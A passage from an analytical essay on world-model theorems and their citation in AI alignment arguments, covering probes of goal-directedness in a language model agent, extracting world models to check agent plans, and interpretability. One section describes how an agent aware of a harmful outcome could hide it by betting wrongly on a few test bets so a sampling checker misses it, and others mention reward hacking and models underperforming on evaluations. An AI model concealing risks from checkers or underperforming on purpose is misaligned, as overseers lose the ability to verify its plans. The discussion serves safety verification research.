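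A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, since it might be pursuing a different goal, such as finishing quickly. The score can be too high if the model doesn't do its best on the separate steps, because the researchers will then underestimate its abilities.

### Looking for goals inside a model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activity. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to find its way through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, which it could see in full. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, but the model made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls.

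An irrelevant object also affected the model's route. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

This is some evidence that something other than the stated goal influenced the model, but that influence could be a habit rather than another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that, in humans, habits respond much less to changes in an outcome's value than goal-directed behaviour does. A tester could therefore tell the model that picking up the key ends the game. If the model understood this and still went for the key, a habit would be the more likely explanation.

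A nonlinear probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares from the model's internal activity. Its best estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were on average less than two squares off. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to the decoded map, and so were 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid. The 58% figure is hard to interpret because two of the four directions are often optimal on an open grid, so a slightly misplaced goal could make many wrong moves look right. The real grid predicted the model's moves a little better than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single position each for the model and the goal.

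Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves from its internal activity. Using activity from before the model reasoned about its move, the probe correctly predicted the next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Using activity from after the reasoning, it was better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting the next five. So the model seems to represent outcomes and to have at least a rough plan. But when the researchers edited the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they edited every layer at once. They conclude that they have not established a causal link between the decoded representations and the model's behaviour.

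### Tasks too varied for a lookup table

The best reply to these counterexamples is that a system of limited size can't store an answer for every situation. If it does well on a broad range of new tasks, it must work out the answers, and search is a general way to do that.

This is a good argument against lookup tables, as the earlier count of goals that join two sequences showed. If the maze of 625 squares also had 100 doors, each open or closed, there would be about $5\times10^{35}$ combinations of door settings, position and destination, far more than any model could store.

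However, the number of situations matters less than how often old answers fail in new ones. If closing doors changed the best move in only 10% of cases, the 98-kilobyte table for the maze with every door open would still be right 90% of the time. A theorem that allowed mistakes in 10% of cases could not rule out that table.

A short rule can also replace a table. Anyone who keeps a hand on the right-hand wall will eventually get through any maze without loops, however many such mazes there are. The rule requires no map and no search, but it wastes time. Suppose a maze has 20 junctions, five steps apart, each with a dead end that takes ten steps to enter and leave. If the dead ends are on the left or right at random, the rule leads into about half of them. The best route takes 100 steps, so the rule's success depends on the time limit:

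| Time limit | Success rate of the wall-following rule | Average shortfall the theorem must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | No theorem possible |
| Twice the best route | 59% | 41% |
| 1.5 times the best route | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| 1.2 times the best route | 0.02% | 99.98% |

The theorem could therefore allow a lot of error if every shortcut failed on the tasks, but none if a shortcut always worked. Let $h$ be the highest average performance, as a fraction of the best possible, that any system within the size limit can achieve without search. The average shortfall that the theorem allows must be less than $1-h$. The table shows what is needed to exclude one rule, but a proof would need an upper bound on $h$, which covers every rule within the size limit that doesn't use search.

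A limit on the worst shortfall would exclude shortcuts more easily, since a single complete failure violates it, but trained models would probably violate it too.

Proving a limit on $h$ is likely to be very difficult. Computer scientists have not even proved that NP-complete problems lack a fast general solution. One of these problems is dividing blocks into two towers of equal height, which Everitt and colleagues used as a task. The proof would also have to address the algorithm that mixes modelling with planning, either by defining search to include it or by showing that such systems are too slow or too large.

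The words "very probably" also need a definition. One could treat shorter programs as more likely, halving the probability with each extra bit. If the shortest competent program with search were ten bits shorter than the shortest without it, the one with search would be about a thousand times more likely. But if the definition of competence allows more mistakes, even shorter programs can qualify. The wall-following rule, for example, is probably shorter than a program that finds the shortest route. Training doesn't choose programs by length, so the theorem would also need a premise about what training tends to find.

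Even a proof that the system searches would not show that it has a goal of its own, because the agent in the maze receives its destination as an input. A theorem showing that would need the premise that the system keeps steering towards the same outcome under different instructions and despite varied obstacles. A system that always followed its instructions would not meet this premise, even if it had a goal of its own.

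## How the theorems have been cited in alignment arguments

No theorem yet lets us infer an agent's goals from its competence, but researchers already use the world-model theorems in arguments about how to build AI systems and keep them safe. Richens and colleagues, who proved the recovery theorem, make some of the boldest claims. Their slides for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning list "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) among the theorem's consequences, along with a guarantee that one can extract an accurate world model from any sufficiently capable agent and use it to verify the agent's plans. Their paper states limits that the slides omit. The theorem covers only environments that the agent fully observes, and it proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

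### No model-free path

A model-free method trains a policy directly, without learning how the environment works. The theorem doesn't rule out producing a general agent this way, because it applies to any finished policy, however it was produced. If a model-free method produced an agent that met the theorem's premise, that agent's policy would encode a world model.

A long horizon isn't enough to make a world model necessary, although the slides attribute the need for one to "long-horizon tasks". In a world with 20 states and five actions, an agent that maximises a single reward over an unlimited future needs only 46 bits of information about its environment. The lay summary by Richens and colleagues claims that there is "no capability without understanding" and compares an agent to a chess player, who needs a mental model of the board, the moves and the opponent. But winning at chess is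 only one goal, and to meet the theorem's premise a player would also have to be good at many others, such as losing the queen before the rooks.

Richens and colleagues conclude that researchers should favour architectures with an explicit world model, since learning one "cannot be avoided". The theorem doesn't compare training methods, though. If every general agent learns a world model, that could equally be a reason to use model-free training and get the world model as a by-product.

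The paper claims that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. The best defence of this claim concerns data. An agent can't encode information it never received, even if it is trained with model-free methods, which people hoped would avoid the difficulty of learning how a complicated environment works. Estimating a button's probability of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 presses with any method. An agent that meets a demanding version of the premise must have had that much evidence from somewhere. This supports the claim, as long as "accurate" means only as accurate as the agent's depth and failure rate require.

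The slides also suggest that an agent trained on simple tasks will learn a world model and then generalise to new tasks. The paper adds "in principle", which matters because an agent could do well on the diagnostic goals, and so encode every transition probability, but fail at everything else.

Alibaba's Qwen Team cites the theorem twice in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which introduces language models trained to simulate an agent's environment. The paper first credits Richens and colleagues with proving that world models are "necessary for general-purpose agents". This omits the theorem's dependence on failure rate and goal depth, and its assumption of a fixed, fully observed environment. The paper also uses "world model" in a different sense from the theorem. The Qwen models predict the next observation, such as a terminal's output or the screen that follows a tap, and an agent using a terminal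 doesn't see the computer's whole state. Nayebi's results on bets about future observations would be closer to this setting, but they have different premises.

The second citation supports the claim that an agent able to predict feedback before acting "can in principle perform no worse" than one that can't. That is roughly the older claim that a world model is sufficient for good performance, whereas Richens and colleagues prove that one is necessary. The quoted claim is true in principle because an agent can ignore its predictions, but in practice bad predictions can mislead it and making them takes time. The paper's main argument is experimental, however. Agents trained first on prediction performed better on seven agent benchmarks, and this result does not depend on the theorem.

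### Extracting a model to check plans

Several safety proposals need a world model that people can use to check what an AI system will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model predicts the system's effects, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to have no goals of its own. It would combine a world model that generates causal theories with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions.

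More recent proposals have similar requirements. *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests an "Engineer AI" that would prove its designs safe, with non-AI methods checking the proofs. The paper points out that any such proof depends on a world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that can be formally analyzed.

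The designers of these systems intend to build the world model, so they don't need a theorem that other agents already have one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the long-term plan for Scientist AI, in which developers would train the model from scratch and could then use it as a guardrail for any agent. Richens and colleagues worry that agents will become capable in environments that nobody can model well enough for this approach to work. They propose extracting the model from the agent instead, because the model should improve as the agent does, particularly at long tasks, where they expect problems such as reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what people intended) to matter most.

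Extracting an agent's world model from its choices could help if the agent knows that its plan will cause harm and intends to carry it out anyway. The extracted model might show the harm to a checker who would otherwise miss it. If the agent doesn't know about the harm, the model probably won't include it, and the checker will miss it too.

#### A rare and harmful event

Suppose an agent maintains a company's database, and one of its clean-up commands has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping the customer records each time it runs. A plan that runs the command 100 times has a 9.5% chance of wiping them. If the agent is deterministic and has a failure rate of 0.5 on bets of 50 attempts, it has to bet that no wipes will occur, because the chance of that is 95%. The recovered model then gives the command a wipe probability of zero. The checker would approve the plan, because the agent's choices don't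 reveal the risk even though the agent is competent on every goal in the test.

A more cautious checker could use the highest probability that fits the agent's choices. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly recommends that the model cover all effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, err on the side of overestimating them. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can bet on no wipes only if the chance of no wipes is at least 1/3. If the agent makes that bet for 50 attempts, the checker knows that the command wipes the records at most 2.2% of the time. The plan could then have up to an 89% chance of wiping them, so the checker would reject it. But the checker would also reject the plan if the command were harmless, because the agent would make the same bets.

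To show that the probability is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs a bet on about 11,000 attempts and has to know that the agent's failure rate on that bet is at most 0.5. The tester could check the failure rate by playing the bet out in a simulator. But three plays would take 33,000 attempts, and if none of those attempts wiped the records, the tester could be 95% confident that the probability was below 1 in 10,000 without consulting the agent.

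The tester could instead infer the agent's competence from harmless commands, reasoning that if it bets well on thousands of those, it probably bets well on this one too. This seems to me the most promising form of the proposal, but the theorem doesn't justify the inference, which is most likely to fail for rare events. If the true probability of a wipe is 1 in 1,000 and the agent learned from records of 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that the records include no wipes. The agent might then confidently bet on none in 11,000 attempts, and a checker who assumed a failure rate of 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the probability was below 1 in 10,000.

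An agent that knows about the danger might also hide it. The simulated claims office had about a million possible bets of 1,000 attempts each. To hide a 1% chance that a claim goes missing, the agent would have to bet wrongly on only ten of them. A random sample of 10,000 bets would miss all ten about 90% of the time, so a tester looking for concealment should concentrate on the dangerous transitions.

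#### Harm that cannot be undone

The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible harm. If the company has no backups, the agent can't make more attempts after a wipe. It could win a bet on "at least one wipe in 50 attempts" only if the wipe came on the fiftieth, so an optimal agent would bet on no wipes whenever the probability of a wipe on each attempt was below 1/2. The recovery method would therefore return zero even for a command that wiped the records 40% of the time. In a simulator, the tester could fix this with a reset, or with bets that end at the first wipe.

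#### Whether anyone could run the method

The published algorithm can't feasibly recover a whole world model from a frontier agent because it needs separate bets for every combination of state, action and next state. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in an environment with 20 states and left scalable versions to future work.

Checking one plan would take less work. The theorem's goals can refer to any set of states, so a single bet can cover all the harmful outcomes of an action. The number of states the plan might reach is a bigger problem. If each action has five possible outcomes and no states recur, there are nearly ten million possible states after ten actions. A tester could avoid this by treating the whole plan as one attempt and asking the agent to bet on how many attempts would end in harm. That takes only a few bets and doesn't require a recovered model, but the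 tester still has to know that the agent bets competently.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that a model's predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish that a system is safe, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. In the database example, a checker with a perfect model could still approve a dangerous plan if the specification didn't mention customer records.

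### Looking for the model inside a network

Richens and colleagues also cite their theorem in support of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity. They argue that any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, because its policy is a function of those activations.

This is true of the activations for all the goals taken together, but the activations for one goal only have to determine the agent's action for that goal. When the agent decides whether to bet on more than 12 successes in 50, its activations only need to encode "open with B" and may not contain the value of $p$ at all. A researcher who probes the network on one input is therefore not guaranteed to find the model. The argument works better for an agent that learns about its environment before it receives a goal. Nayebi's theorem on memory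 limits how often such an agent can forget distinctions that its later bets will depend on, though the information may still not be easy to read.

The forum post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* goes much further. It predicts that an AI's world model will be a separate module, made of consistently formatted parts that represent concepts people would recognise, and argues that reading this module perfectly would be enough for robust alignment. The argument relies mainly on the natural abstraction hypothesis (roughly, that different minds tend to converge on the same concepts) and on the expected existence of interfaces inside a mind.

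A recovery theorem can't supply either of these, because a lookup table also encodes a world model and has no such module. The better evidence for the post's view is empirical. For example, Beckmann and colleagues found a readable map of Manhattan inside the taxi network, even though the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes looked little like the real one. But the Sudoku network that Kniazev and Fijalkow studied represented its board by rows, columns and boxes, not cell by cell as researchers might have expected.

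Another post, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argues that to do well on hard, long-horizon problems, a system has to keep pursuing a target despite many obstacles, and that from the outside this looks like wanting something. By its own description, the post only "vaguely argues" for this. It then claims, with "even less argument", that the system needn't want the particular target it was trained to pursue. World-model theorems take the agent's goal as given, so they wouldn't strengthen either claim.

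*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* lists world models, general-purpose search and modularity as examples of properties that the selection-theorems programme aims to derive, not as settled features of capable agents.

### Variables that resemble emotions

Nayebi claims in the paper's abstract that strong performance on a mixture of tasks forces an agent to have "persistent regime-tracking variables resembling functional primitives of emotion". A regime is a hidden condition that changes which answers are right. For example, button A on a machine might usually work when the battery is fresh and usually fail when it is flat, while nothing on the machine shows the battery's state.

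The claim rests on Corollary 4, which applies the theorem on memory to regimes. If enough of the bets depend on the battery, an agent with low average regret must usually remember something that distinguishes a fresh battery from a flat one.

The corollary doesn't prove that the agent has a single variable for the regime, that the information persists once the tests stop depending on it, or that the regime affects attention or learning, as emotions do. A program with one bit for "battery flat" would satisfy the corollary.

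In the body of the paper, Nayebi compares these variables to emotional or bodily states only by analogy, and for embodied agents. He describes the claim as structural, does not commit to a particular theory of emotion or any view about subjective experience, and makes no claims about consciousness. He also states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states that its goals never test.

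The comparison with emotion is most reasonable when a regime changes the right answer to many different questions. An agent that doesn't know which question will come next then has to remember the regime to answer any of them, a little like the way fear can affect many decisions at once. But "regime-tracking memory" would describe the result just as well, and readers of the abstract would be less likely to take it as a finding about feelings.

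### Older and more careful citations

Overstated citations of this kind long predate the recent theorems. Conant and Ashby's paper has been popular for decades, with over 1,700 citations according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. The note *good regulator theorem* reports that people usually take the theorem as a strong argument that AI needs model-based techniques. The proof doesn't support this, because a regulator that always does the same thing can count as a model.

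A commenter on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* worries that people cite the theorem because they believe its title and haven't checked the proof. Wentworth, also quoted on the page, said the original paper had "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Someone who wants the stronger conclusion could instead cite his repaired version in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, as long as they mention that it assumes optimal play, minimal memory and a rich enough set of games.

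Citing these theorems accurately doesn't take much space. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* restates Richens and colleagues' result in one sentence that includes the regret bounds, the rich family of multi-step goals and the fixed environment. Cifuentes writes that the result holds "under a particular framework" and describes that framework, including its full observability and deterministic policy. Harwood and colleagues say that their result concerns only how much information a policy contains, not the form of a world model. They hope that future theorems will let people infer a model's accuracy from an agent's performance and judge when to trust it. Virgo and colleagues put "Good Regulator Theorem" in quotation marks in their title and accept that the model they attribute to a regulator may be trivial.

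Lu and colleagues qualify their claims more carefully in some places than in others. Their proof that no imperfect agent can keep a uniform failure rate at every depth covers only deterministic agents without memory, but in the conclusion they state the result for "any non-optimal agent". In the abstract, they claim that the results enable "the certifiable deployment of general agents". In the discussion, however, they describe their method as a "scoped" audit, limited to transitions that someone can verify in a trusted test environment, and say that it doesn't cover deployment in an unknown world without further assumptions.
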